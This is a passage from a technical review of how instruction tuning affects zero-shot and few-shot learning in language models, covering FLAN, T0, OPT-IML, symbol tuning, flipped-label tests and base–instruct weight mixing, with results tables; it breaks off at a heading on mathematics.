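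Instruction tuning did not help on some tasks. FLAN beat zero-shot LaMDA-PT on only three of seven commonsense and coreference tasks (coreference means working out what a word such as "it" refers to). The zero-shot score fell from 57.0 to 56.4 on HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a passage, and from 68.3 to 67.3 on Winogrande, a coreference test. On ReCoRD, which asks for a name missing from a news text, the few-shot score fell from 87.6 to 77.0. Wei and colleagues suggested that an instruction adds nothing to these tasks because they already amount to continuing a text.

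Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) tested that suggestion in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* on their own instruction-tuned model, T0, which had the same weakness. Removing the instruction from the HellaSwag prompt raised T0's accuracy from 33.7% to 57.9%. Removing it from the Winogrande prompt made no substantial difference, so the explanation fits only one of the two tasks.

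### Does tuning hurt small models?

Wei and colleagues also tuned LaMDA models of five sizes, from 422 million to 137 billion parameters, on about 40 tasks and tested them zero-shot on NLI, closed-book questions and commonsense tasks. Tuning clearly raised scores at 68 and 137 billion parameters and lowered them at 8 billion and below. They suggested that the drop occurred because a small model uses up its capacity learning the training tasks.

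Other results conflict with this. MetaICL improved a 770-million-parameter model, but that model was tested with 16 demonstrations and no instructions. T0 is a closer comparison because it was also trained on instructions and tested zero-shot. It has 11 billion parameters and was trained on 39 datasets, using prompts written by 36 volunteers. Sanh and colleagues held out four entire task types, including NLI. Average accuracy on the eleven held-out datasets was 43.0% before tuning and 60.8% after.

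Sanh and colleagues also reported that tuning helps at 3 billion parameters, but the evidence for that is weaker. Their 3-billion-parameter T0 averaged 51.0%, and the only untuned model in the same table has 11 billion parameters. On six of the eleven datasets, the small T0 scored within 2.5 points of random guessing.

They offered two explanations for the conflict with FLAN, one of which was that their prompts were more varied. Variety did help in their experiments, where training on about eight prompts per dataset instead of one raised the average from 55.9% to 60.8%. But the single-prompt version had already gained 13 points, so a lack of variety cannot explain why FLAN's small models got worse.

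The other explanation was the starting model. T0 comes from T5, which has one part that reads the input and another that writes the output, and which learned mainly by filling in gaps in text. LaMDA learned only to predict the next token. This difference may contribute, but small models trained only to predict the next token have also improved after tuning, as GPT-2 Large did in the MetaICL experiments. Iyer and colleagues tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter version of OPT, Meta's open counterpart to GPT-3, on 1,991 tasks. Its zero-shot score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, rose from 23.5% to 34.9%, but its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning and language tasks, fell from 27.9% to 26.5%.

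The capacity explanation also fits poorly with later work. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) tuned T5 models of five sizes on up to about 1,800 tasks, and only the smallest model's MMLU score peaked before the full number of tasks. If small models lacked the capacity to learn 40 tasks without performing worse, tuning on 1,800 should have hurt them much more.

Different baselines probably explain part of the conflict. The untuned model behind T0 scored within five points of random guessing on all eleven datasets, so tuning could hardly lower its scores. A third of FLAN's size experiment was commonsense tasks. Several of these ask for the continuation of a text, which an untuned model can do reasonably well without being able to follow instructions. None of these studies retrained the 8-billion-parameter LaMDA on a different mixture of tasks, so the cause remains uncertain.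 However, the later results make a general size threshold at 8 billion parameters unlikely.

### Mixing zero-shot and few-shot prompts in training

T0 was trained on prompts without demonstrations. When Iyer and colleagues later tested it with five demonstrations, its average score over twelve datasets was 47.8, down from 53.8 with none. On RTE, an NLI dataset, its accuracy fell from 80.2% to 47.3%, which is no better than guessing between the two possible answers. A model can evidently learn to follow instructions and still be unable to use a prompt that also contains demonstrations.

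Longpre and colleagues showed that the training format can prevent this. They tuned a 3-billion-parameter T5 model on a mixture of zero-shot prompts, few-shot prompts with two, three or five demonstrations, and prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning. They then removed one component at a time. Each table cell gives the zero-shot score, then the few-shot score. "Familiar tasks" are eight tasks from the training data, tested on new examples.

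| Training mixture | Familiar tasks | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 73.8 / 74.8 | 50.3 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 39.3 |
| Without few-shot prompts | 72.5 / 62.2 | 47.3 / 38.7 | 27.6 / 30.8 |
| Without step-by-step reasoning | 73.3 / 73.2 | 47.5 / 46.9 | 18.2 / 30.0 |
| Without reversed tasks (such as writing a question for a given answer) | 73.8 / 74.1 | 41.7 / 41.2 | 18.4 / 24.2 |
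| Without balancing the data sources | 71.2 / 73.1 | 45.4 / 45.8 | 15.1 / 24.3 |

Removing the few-shot prompts cut few-shot scores by 12.6 points on familiar tasks and 13.7 on MMLU. No other ingredient affected either score as much. Zero-shot scores fell by 1.3 and 3.0 points respectively, although the zero-shot score on BIG-Bench Hard rose slightly. On MMLU, the model trained without few-shot prompts scored 8.6 points lower with demonstrations than without them, the same kind of failure as T0's.

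The exact mix of zero-shot and few-shot training prompts hardly mattered. Making 5% of the prompts few-shot was enough to raise zero-shot scores markedly, and making at least 10% of them zero-shot raised few-shot scores. Both scores peaked when between 10% and 90% of the data was few-shot. Longpre and colleagues had expected a trade-off between zero-shot and few-shot performance, particularly in a model this small, but found none.

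Every model in this comparison is instruction-tuned, so the 13.7 points are the gain from using one training format over another, not the gain from instruction tuning itself.

Training with a fixed number of demonstrations creates a different problem. For *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected 1,616 tasks with written definitions from 88 contributors. They used 757 of them to train Tk-Instruct, an 11-billion-parameter T5 model whose prompts contain a task definition and two demonstrations. On 119 held-out English tasks, it scored 9.9 ROUGE-L points higher than InstructGPT, a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained further with human feedback. ROUGE-L measures how much of a reference answer appears in the model's answer in the same order.

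Iyer and colleagues retested Tk-Instruct on 44 of the tasks with different numbers of demonstrations. It scored 46.1 with none, 65.3 with two and 58.4 with five. The model had adapted to prompts with exactly two demonstrations.

### When demonstrations in the training data hurt

Iyer and colleagues tried to avoid this by varying the number of demonstrations. They tuned the 30-billion-parameter OPT model on examples with zero to five demonstrations each, most often zero, and compared it with a model trained on the same tasks without demonstrations. The averages below cover twelve categories of task, some of them new to the model. The last three columns show individual categories with five demonstrations in the prompt.

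| Training examples that include demonstrations | Average, zero-shot | Average, five-shot | Word analogies | Step-by-step reasoning | Detecting toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 56.0 | 55.9 | 18.3 | 66.9 |
| 7.5% | 43.9 | 51.6 | 36.5 | 3.3 | 62.2 |
| 33% | 43.8 | 53.8 | 41.2 | 5.2 | 72.8 |
| 33%, loss also covers the demonstrations | 45.2 | 55.0 | 35.9 | 16.9 | 75.3 |

Training with demonstrations lowered the five-shot average in every version, by 1.0 to 4.4 points. The losses were concentrated in word analogies, reasoning and stereotype detection. When a third of the training examples included demonstrations, five of the other seven categories improved, with question answering rising from 58.0 to 64.9.

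The pattern suggests that the problem is the form of the answers. The categories where scores fell require the model to write an answer in a particular format, and the tuned models stopped following it. On reasoning tasks, they gave short answers even though the demonstrations spelled out each step. Scores mostly rose on tasks where the model only ranks given options, with gains of 2 to 3 points on MMLU.

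Iyer and colleagues traced much of the trouble to the separator between demonstrations, which was always three line breaks. The models had overfitted to it, and changing it at test time greatly reduced the failures. The fourth version in the table also helped, by training the model on the first demonstration's answer and everything after it instead of the final answer alone. This gave the model more text to learn from in each long prompt.

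This probably explains why OPT-IML and the Flan Collection got different results. The Flan Collection's prompts varied the separators, the spacing and the position of the instruction. Longpre and colleagues thought this variety was a likely reason for their better results, though they did not test it separately. The two studies suggest that demonstrations in the training data help when their layout varies and can hurt when it is always the same.

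### Few-shot scores before and after tuning

The released OPT-IML models were trained without demonstrations. Iyer and colleagues compared them with untuned OPT at 30 and 175 billion parameters on several collections of tests. Each cell again gives the zero-shot score, then the few-shot score.

| Tests (demonstrations in the few-shot prompt) | OPT 30B | OPT-IML 30B | OPT 175B | OPT-IML 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
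| 14 standard tasks, prompts from GPT-3 (32) | 59.2 / 60.5 | 66.3 / 64.4 | 61.4 / 69.9 | 68.2 / 70.3 |
| 12 tasks from the T0 tests, several prompts each (5) | 44.9 / 45.9 | 48.3 / 50.1 | 46.5 / 48.8 | 53.2 / 55.6 |
| 15 tasks from the FLAN tests, several prompts each (5) | 39.2 / 43.1 | 60.9 / 58.3 | 40.6 / 45.8 | 65.7 / 65.6 |
| 44 Super-NaturalInstructions tasks (5) | 32.3 / 44.8 | 47.9 / 46.9 | 33.3 / 45.2 | 51.5 / 53.0 |

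Few-shot scores rose in every row, but by very different amounts. At 175 billion parameters, the gain was 0.4 points on the standard tasks and 19.8 on the FLAN tests.

The 3.9-point gain on the standard tasks at 30 billion parameters depends on CommitmentBank, the dataset with 56 test examples. With demonstrations, untuned OPT scored 5.7% on it, far below chance, and the tuned model scored 78.6%. Tuning lowered the average few-shot score on the other 13 tasks from 64.7 to 63.3. At 175 billion parameters, excluding CommitmentBank favors the tuned model, which then leads by 1.7 points.

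Much of the difference between the rows comes from the prompts. OpenAI carefully selected the standard-task prompts for GPT-3, while the T0 and FLAN tests average over many wordings, including poor ones. When Sanh and colleagues gave GPT-3 ten different prompts for RTE, nine produced roughly random answers, although OpenAI had reported 63.5%. Instruction tuning thus seems to help a model perform better on an unselected prompt more than it improves the best score the model can reach. Someone who has already found a good few-shot prompt will gain less from it.

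The FLAN tests also contain question-answering tasks of a kind that OPT-IML was trained on, which inflates the scores in that row. On OpenBookQA, the larger model's few-shot score rose from 52.6 to 76.5. Scores fell on MultiWoZ, which differed from the training data and requires the model to keep track of what a user has asked for during a conversation. Five-shot scores there dropped from 87.6 to 40.0 at 30 billion parameters and from 79.9 to 59.0 at 175 billion.

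Unlike T0, OPT-IML did not collapse when given demonstrations, but it gained little from them. Iyer and colleagues suggested that models built only to continue text adapt to few-shot prompts more readily than models like T5. Their training mixture also contained 5% ordinary pretraining text, and they found that adding up to 10% raised five-shot scores on new tasks.

*Better Language Models Without Massive Compute* (Wei and Tay, November 2022) describes Flan-PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google instruction-tuned on more than 1,800 tasks, with and without demonstrations. The post reports a 10% improvement over the original PaLM across a set of difficult benchmarks, but for a version that also received extra pretraining of a different kind. Its charts average four benchmarks together, so they do not isolate few-shot performance.

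Iyer and colleagues gathered few-shot scores for PaLM and other models. The scores below are for MMLU with five demonstrations. Guessing among the four options gives 25%.

| Model | Untuned | Instruction-tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 11B | 25.9 | 54.9 | 29.0 |
| OPT 30B | 26.1 | 43.2 | 17.1 |
| OPT 175B | 34.2 | 47.1 | 12.9 |
| PaLM 62B | 55.1 | 59.6 | 4.5 |
| PaLM 540B | 71.3 | 73.5 | 2.2 |

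Models that performed better before tuning gained less from it. T5 and the smaller OPT model scored at about chance before tuning, so their large gains reflect learning to answer such questions at all. The task mixtures differed but were similar in size, with 1,800 to 2,000 tasks each. The pattern is less extreme on BIG-Bench Hard. With three demonstrations, PaLM 62B rose from 37.4 to 47.5 and PaLM 540B from 49.1 to 57.9, so even a strong model gained almost 9 points on harder tasks.

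### The number of training tasks

Nearly all of these studies found that training on more tasks improves zero-shot scores on new tasks, but they counted tasks differently. Wei and colleagues added task types one at a time, from one to seven, and the average score on three held-out types kept rising. Only sentiment analysis contributed almost nothing. Using four datasets per type instead of one raised held-out performance by almost 10%, whereas using more templates per dataset made hardly any difference.

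When Sanh and colleagues went from 39 training datasets to 49 for T0, adding mostly question answering datasets, the median score fell on three of the five held-out NLI datasets. On RTE it dropped from 81.2% to 65.0%. They wrote that the median rose on all five at this step and again at 55 datasets, but their full table of results supports only the second claim.

Longpre and colleagues tested the widest range of training-task counts, from 8 to more than 1,800. Each doubling of the number of tasks raised MMLU scores by a roughly similar number of points. On tasks seen in training, scores peaked at around 200 training tasks and then declined, though less in larger models. Iyer and colleagues increased the number of tasks from 16 to 1,024 and also saw gains on new tasks, but no change on those seen in training.

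The number of tasks can be a poor guide to their value, however. Super-NaturalInstructions supplies about 1,550 of the roughly 1,800 tasks in the Flan Collection, but when Longpre and colleagues gave each source equal weight and then left it out, MMLU fell by only 0.5 points, from 47.3 to 46.8. Leaving out the datasets that came only from T0's collection, which are far fewer, lowered the score by 2.6 points. Super-NaturalInstructions may add so little because its tasks all share one format. Similarly, 13 varied tasks did about as well as 61 in the MetaICL experiments.

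Instruction tuning improves few-shot scores less reliably than zero-shot scores. Iyer and colleagues increased the number of training task categories from 4 to 93 and tested the model on new tasks. Zero-shot scores improved, while five-shot scores were mixed and tended to fall. The first four categories already contained 673 tasks, so the experiment cannot show what the first few hundred tasks contribute.

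## Do tuned models learn from the labels in the prompt?

Tuned models mostly do not learn from the labels in the prompt, unless their training used meaningless labels. A model tuned with MetaICL scored almost as well when researchers replaced the labels in its prompts with random ones. Instruction tuning made models less likely to follow demonstrations that contradict the labels' usual meaning. Symbol tuning, which trains models on arbitrary labels, raised accuracy by 9 to 16 points when a prompt stated the task but used arbitrary labels. With ordinary prompts it added only one or two points, and it lowered the accuracy of a small model.

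### Recognising a task and learning one

Demonstrations can help a model identify a task it already knows or teach it a new mapping from inputs to labels. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) calls the first ability "task recognition" and the second "task learning".

A model that only recognises tasks gives the same answer however the inputs and labels are paired:

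P(y | x_test, (x_1, y_1), …, (x_k, y_k)) = P(y | x_test, {x_1, …, x_k}, {y_1, …, y_k})

The right-hand side contains the same inputs and the same labels, but no information about which label belongs to which input.

Pan and colleagues tested untuned GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 classification datasets with three kinds of prompt. Ordinary prompts with correct labels let models use both task recognition and task learning. Prompts with random labels let them use only task recognition. Prompts with numbers as labels and no description of the task require task learning.

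With random labels, accuracy hardly changed with the size of the model or the number of demonstrations. Even the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 scored about 10 points above chance with eight demonstrations. With numbers as labels, large models improved steeply with more demonstrations, while small models stayed about equally bad. The largest GPT-3 and the 66-billion-parameter OPT needed only 16 demonstrations to do as well with numbers as with ordinary labels.

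This kind of learning is modest, however, because a model that sorts film reviews into "0" and "1" has only learned new names for a distinction it already knew. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this could be an advanced form of task recognition, and most of the experiments below have the same limitation.

The two abilities may also interfere with each other. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tracked both during pretraining and found that they compete, and that in-context learning is worse where the competition is stronger.

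### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran the random-label test on MetaICL and five untuned models, from GPT-2 Large to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, using up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Each prompt held 16 demonstrations. The labels were correct in one version and drawn at random from the permitted ones in another, so that the pairing of inputs and labels in the second version carried no information about the task.

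Replacing the correct labels in the prompt with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points for nearly every model, including GPT-3. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. The paper's main text reports a drop of only 0.1 to 0.9 points for MetaICL. The appendix reports a larger drop of 1.9 points for MetaICL on classification with channel scoring, compared with 5.0 for GPT-J, the untuned 6-billion-parameter model.

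Demonstrations helped even when every label was wrong. On classification, MetaICL kept 92% of the improvement that correct demonstrations gave over no demonstrations, and on multiple choice it kept all of the improvement. GPT-J kept 97% on multiple choice but lost nearly 10 points on classification, so it was using the labels to some extent.

Min and colleagues then removed other parts of the demonstrations to find out what MetaICL did use. With direct scoring, they replaced the inputs with random sentences from news articles and attached random labels. This left only the permitted labels and the layout, but the model kept 95% of the improvement on classification and 82% on multiple choice. With channel scoring, they left the real inputs in place and attached random English words, and the model kept 82% of the improvement on classification and 86% on multiple choice. Listing only inputs or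 only labels, with no pairing, lowered accuracy to about the level without demonstrations, or below it.

Their explanation is that meta-training teaches the model to rely on whatever is easiest to use. The model can easily copy the layout and the kind of text it has to produce, which is a label in direct scoring and an input in channel scoring, but the link between inputs and labels is harder to use.

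If this is right, the 4 to 6 points that MetaICL gained in the original experiments came mainly from better use of the prompt's layout, list of labels and subject matter. That would help with any task the model can already partly do, but not with a task whose labels follow an unfamiliar rule.

This conclusion has limits. Several untuned models with direct scoring were no better than chance on many classification datasets, so random labels could hardly lower their scores. The averages also hide large differences between datasets. Random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on a set of sentences from financial news. Pan and colleagues also found that the gap between correct and random labels widens in larger models. MetaICL has only 770 million parameters, and untuned models of that size show little task learning either. The experiment therefore shows that meta-training on natural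 labels did not produce task learning in a small model, but it leaves open what the same training would do to a large one.

### Flipped labels

A stricter test swaps the labels, so that the demonstrations contradict the meaning of the words:

```
A warm and very funny film.            negative
I looked at my watch all evening.      positive
The songs alone are worth the ticket.  negative
A tired plot and wooden acting.
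```

When the labels in the demonstrations are flipped, a model that follows them answers "positive" for a negative input, while one that relies on what the words normally mean answers "negative". Some studies score this test against the true labels and others against the flipped ones. The figures below all give the share of answers that follow the flipped labels. With two labels, chance is 50%.

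*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), by a group at Google, compares PaLM with its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The tests used six datasets and 16 demonstrations per label. When the label on every demonstration was flipped, PaLM followed the new labels up to 69% of the time, while Flan-PaLM did no better than chance at any size. Small untuned models mostly kept to the labels' usual meaning, and even the largest GPT-3 only reached chance, so the ability to follow flipped labels appeared only in some of the strongest models of the time.

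However, instruction tuning improved another kind of learning from labels. When the same researchers replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no prior meaning to override, Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM. The gain was largest at 8 billion parameters, at 9.6 points, which brought that model almost level with the untuned 62-billion-parameter version. Instruction tuning seems to have made the models better at linking new labels to known categories, but also more reliant on the meanings of labels they already knew.

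Ignoring the labels in the prompt can be useful if the demonstrations contain labelling mistakes, but it is a problem for a company that uses "critical" to label its best customers, because the model has to learn that meaning from the prompt.

### How symbol tuning works

For symbol tuning, Wei and colleagues started from Flan-PaLM and built each training prompt as follows:

1. Pick one of 22 public datasets. They cover seven types of task, including sentiment, natural language inference, paraphrase detection and topic classification.
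2. Pick a number between 2 and 10, and draw that many demonstrations for each class.
3. Replace each class label with a random symbol from a list of about 30,000. A third of these are integers, a third are combinations of letters and a third are English words. All demonstrations of a class within the prompt get the same symbol.
4. Lay the items out in one of ten formats, such as "Input: … Output: …", with no instruction.
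5. Add one more item and train the model to output the symbol for its class.

Each prompt built from the same dataset gets new symbols. "Foo" may stand for a good review in one prompt and for a pair of sentences that aren't paraphrases in another, so memorising what a symbol means doesn't lower the loss. The tuning takes 1,000 to 4,000 steps, compared with at least 21,000 for Flan-PaLM's original tuning.

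To check whether the consistent pairing mattered, Wei and colleagues also trained on prompts where each demonstration got its own random symbol, so there was nothing to learn from the pairs. On test prompts with arbitrary labels, this version did no better than a model without symbol tuning, and sometimes worse. Getting used to strange labels alone therefore doesn't explain the gains.

### Accuracy with and without meaningful labels

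Wei and colleagues tested the model on 11 classification datasets that were not used in either round of tuning, with four demonstrations per class. They varied whether the prompt included an instruction and whether its labels were meaningful. Arbitrary labels came from a list of about 270,000 symbols not used in symbol tuning.

Each cell below gives the accuracy of Flan-PaLM, then its accuracy after further ordinary instruction tuning, then its accuracy after symbol tuning for the same number of steps. Random guessing scores 42.4%. The third model in the table is a 62-billion-parameter PaLM with longer pretraining.

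| Model | Instruction, meaningful labels | No instruction, meaningful labels | Instruction, arbitrary labels | No instruction, arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 63.9 / 59.9 / 57.6 | 61.6 / 61.3 / 54.3 | 42.4 / 44.4 / 58.2 | 44.2 / 45.6 / 52.8 |
| 62B | 74.3 / 75.5 / 75.5 | 70.0 / 70.8 / 70.8 | 57.0 / 59.9 / 71.4 | 50.5 / 54.3 / 60.3 |
| 62B, longer pretraining | 77.3 / 77.1 / 78.9 | 70.3 / 72.2 / 74.5 | 56.3 / 59.0 / 71.8 | 51.0 / 52.4 / 62.1 |
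| 540B | 82.2 / 82.4 / 84.4 | 77.4 / 79.8 / 78.8 | 70.7 / 73.6 / 80.0 | 58.1 / 59.5 / 63.6 |

Symbol tuning helped most on prompts with an instruction but arbitrary labels, where it added 9 to 16 points. The instruction states the task, such as deciding whether a sentence is subjective or objective, so the model only has to learn from the demonstrations which symbol stands for which answer. Without symbol tuning, Flan-PaLM 8B could not do this and scored exactly at chance. When the prompt had no instruction, symbol tuning added 6 to 11 points, but the tuned models still scored only 53 to 64%, so four examples per class were often not enough for them to work out the task.

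On ordinary prompts, with an instruction and meaningful labels, symbol tuning added 1 to 2 points at 62 billion parameters and above. That gain is too small to rely on, because the test sets held 704 items in total and further instruction tuning did exactly as well as symbol tuning on the first 62-billion-parameter model. Scores were also noisy. In the same paper, Flan-PaLM 8B's score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exams, fell from 49.5% to 47.2% after 1,000 more steps of instruction tuning and was back at 49.0% after another 1,000.

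The 8-billion-parameter model lost 6 points of accuracy on ordinary prompts and 7 when the instruction was missing. Further instruction tuning also lowered its accuracy on ordinary prompts by 4 points, so the extra training is responsible for part of that loss. The choice of symbols explains more of it. When Wei and colleagues repeated the tuning with only integers as symbols, the small model's accuracy on ordinary prompts rose from 63.9% to 66.9%, and it still gained 12 points on prompts with an instruction and arbitrary labels. With only English words, its accuracy on ordinary prompts fell to 60.6%, apparently because a small model that learns to treat words as arbitrary labels also relies less on the meaning of labels that do describe their classes.

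The variety of training data also matters. Symbol tuning on only one or two datasets still helped with arbitrary labels but lowered accuracy on prompts with meaningful labels.

### List functions and flipped labels after symbol tuning

Classification with odd labels is close to what the models practised, so Wei and colleagues also tested them on two kinds of task that have no labels and are of a sort absent from the symbol-tuning data. In the list-function tasks, the model sees four pairs of number lists and has to apply the same change to a fifth list, such as removing its last element. In the other set, it has to infer a simple operation on strings of zeros and ones, such as swapping the two digits.

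The table gives accuracy on both, and the share of answers that follow flipped labels on six two-label datasets. Each cell lists its three numbers in the same order as before.

| Model | List functions | Operations on binary strings | Answers following flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 19.2 / 23.1 / 37.4 | 17.6 / 16.5 / 32.9 | 26.5 / 26.3 / 53.0 |
| 62B | 56.1 / 56.3 / 67.2 | 61.2 / 54.1 / 76.5 | 23.8 / 24.2 / 57.5 |
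| 62B, longer pretraining | 54.7 / 65.0 / 70.2 | 64.7 / 68.2 / 78.8 | 27.3 / 26.5 / 62.3 |
| 540B | 69.5 / 68.9 / 73.1 | 63.5 / 61.2 / 68.2 | 20.7 / 19.2 / 54.7 |

On list functions, symbol tuning beat further instruction tuning by 14 points in the smallest model and by 4 in the largest. This is the best evidence that symbol tuning improves learning from examples in general, since the model can't get the answer from the meaning of a label. However, the tasks were the twenty that people find easiest, and operations like removing the last element of a list appear many times in the training data of any model trained on computer code.

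With flipped labels, the tuned models score 53 to 62%, which is 27 to 35 points above Flan-PaLM but not far above the 50% that guessing would give. They no longer stick to the usual meaning of the labels, but they don't reliably adopt the new one either. Wei and colleagues write that the average is not significantly better than chance, although the tuned models did clearly follow the flipped labels on three of the six datasets.

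Nearly all of this change came from the English words among the symbols. Models tuned only on words followed flipped labels 54 to 60% of the time, while those tuned only on integers or letter combinations did so 31 to 34% of the time. Training with "foo" or 4821 teaches a model that new symbols can be labels, but to rely less on the usual meanings of words, it has to train on real words used as arbitrary labels. In the 8-billion-parameter model, training on those words also lowered accuracy on ordinary prompts.

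### Tests on newer models

Flan-PaLM dates from 2022, and later models have had much more varied post-training. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the flipped-label test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 92.5% of the SST-2 film-review sentences correctly with eight correct demonstrations and 47.4% with eight flipped ones, so about half of its answers followed the flipped labels. On news topics, which have four labels, only 21% did.

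The accuracies in Krishna Kumar's tests support the conclusion that eight flipped examples disrupt a small model's answers without getting it to follow the flipped labels. Krishna Kumar draws the stronger conclusion that small models cannot learn flipped labels at all, because a measure called the semantic override rate was exactly zero in every test. But that measure counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label, which is impossible, so it would be zero even for a model that followed the flipped labels perfectly. The prompt also included an instruction to classify the review as positive or negative, which conflicted with the demonstrations.

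A larger comparison of base and instruct models uses false statements instead of demonstrations. For *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) wrote about 66,000 sentences that contradict a known fact, such as "The capital of France is London", in 19 styles from formal to sarcastic. After each sentence they asked the model whether London is the capital of France and whether Paris is. They counted only facts that the model got right without the false sentence, and measured

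context-following rate = C / (C + M)

where C is the number of cases in which both answers agree with the false sentence and M the number in which both agree with the model's own knowledge.

In most of the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models the study compared, the base version followed the false sentence at least as often as the instruct version. The main exception was Qwen3-8B, whose instruct version agreed with the false sentence 18.1% more than its base version. Instruction tuning therefore doesn't affect every model the same way, and the result may depend on the developer's training data, which the study did not examine.

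In the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models followed the false sentences less, whereas in the 2023 flipped-label tests larger models followed the context more. But the tasks differ, because thirty-two consistent examples amount to a rule for the task, while one false claim about Paris is more likely to be a mistake. A model that learns readily from demonstrations could still be right to reject the claim.

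Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, tested something closer to learning from demonstrations. Many of their tasks have answers that the model can't know in advance, such as how a particular person will answer a survey question, which it must predict from their earlier answers. They compared base and instruct versions of Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. The instruct version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and significantly more accurate in 7, two of which involved predicting which chatbot replies a person would prefer. On eight tests of general knowledge and skill, where demonstrations only have to call up what the model already knows, the instruct versions mostly matched or beat the base versions.

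Comparing released instruct models with their base versions can't identify the cause of a difference, because the two differ in many ways at once. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports a controlled experiment that trained models towards one side of six dimensions of opinion, using supervised fine-tuning and two methods that learn from preferences. At first the models could take either side when the prompt called for it. With more training they became harder to move to the opposite side, including on subjects the training had not covered. This loss of flexibility was greater when the training let the model drift further from its base version. The one-sided training itself caused the loss, but the experiment tested opinions, not labelled examples.

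Sorensen and colleagues' remedy, Spectrum Tuning, resembles meta-training. It starts from the base model and trains on sequences that contain a task description followed by many examples in random order, with a loss on every output. The tasks come from more than 40 sources and include individual people's opinions and draws from random distributions, so the examples carry information that the description doesn't. In 15 comparisons with the base models on multiple-choice tasks from new sources, the tuned models were as accurate in 10, more accurate in 3 and less accurate in 2, but they assigned higher probability to the correct answers in 14.

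## When does post-training make few-shot learning worse?

On standard benchmarks, post-training usually changes few-shot scores by a few points, and it lowers them about as often as it raises them. Scores fall more when fine-tuning covers a single task with one answer format, or when the right answer depends on information that only the demonstrations contain. Post-training seems to suppress few-shot learning more than it erases it, because averaging the weights of an instruct model and its base version often gives better few-shot scores than either model.

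### Mixing base and instruct weights

İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, tested 18 pairs of open base and instruct models on 21 tasks, with demonstrations in every prompt. They also tested mixtures of the two models in each pair, a method called partial adaptation. If W_B stands for the base model's weights and W_I for the instruct model's, the mixture has the weights

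W_λ = W_B + λ (W_I − W_B)

where λ runs from 0 (the base model) to 1 (the instruct model) in steps of one eighth. Every weight moves the same fraction of the way. If a weight is 0.20 in the base model and 0.28 in the instruct model, λ = 1/2 sets it to 0.24. The method needs no training, only both sets of weights.

Llama-3 8B averaged 59.4 over the 21 tasks as a base model and 58.3 as an instruct model, so post-training lowered its score by 1.1 points. The mixture with λ = 1/2 scored 61.9, 2.5 points above the base model and 3.6 above the instruct model. However, it was much worse than the instruct model at answering open-ended requests from users. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4o judges whether a model's answer beats one from an older GPT-4 model, the mixture's win rate was 15.8 points below the instruct model's.

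The table shows eight of the 18 pairs. The last column compares the best mixture with the instruct model.

| Model | Base | Instruct | Best mixture | Best λ | Change in AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 2/8 | −16.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 4/8 | −15.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 68.5 | 66.6 | 70.4 | 3/8 | −6.0 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 69.0 | 69.8 | 71.3 | 4/8 | −5.3 |
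| Llama-3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 5/8 | −0.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 56.6 | 53.3 | 58.6 | 2/8 | −6.7 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 57.1 | 58.9 | 59.5 | 6/8 | −1.6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 67.4 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 0 | not measured |

The instruct model scored lower than its base in nine of the 18 pairs and higher in the other nine. The losses were mostly in older models and the gains in newer ones. All four Llama models up to Llama 3 lost 1 to 4 points in post-training, while all five from Llama 3.1 onwards gained 1 to 2. Mistral 7B lost 3.3 points in its first version and gained 1.8 in its third. Developers' post-training recipes seem to have improved in this respect, though the study doesn't show which change was responsible.

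A mixture beat both models in 17 of the 18 pairs. The average gain over the better of the two was about 1.3 points. İrsoy and colleagues chose λ on the same tasks they used to report the gain, and picking the best of nine scores inflates it somewhat. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the pattern, because the best λ for those 17 pairs always lay between 2/8 and 6/8.

A mixture closer to the instruct model loses less of its AlpacaEval win rate. When İrsoy and colleagues allowed the win rate to fall by no more than 1% of its value, Llama-3 70B still gained about 3 points over the instruct model, at λ = 5/8. Llama-3.3 70B gained about 1 point, at λ = 6/8. They suggest that Llama 3.3 gains less because Meta had already averaged several checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) when making it.

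The benchmark is a limited test of the ability to learn from demonstrations. Twelve of the 21 tasks have only one demonstration. Nine of the 21 score answers wholly or partly by word overlap with a short reference, so a chatty answer can lose points even if it is correct. İrsoy and colleagues name this chattiness as a likely cause of the instruct models' losses. They also report no zero-shot scores, so we can't tell from the results whether post-training made the demonstrations less useful or only made the answers longer.

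### Mathematics and clinical calculations

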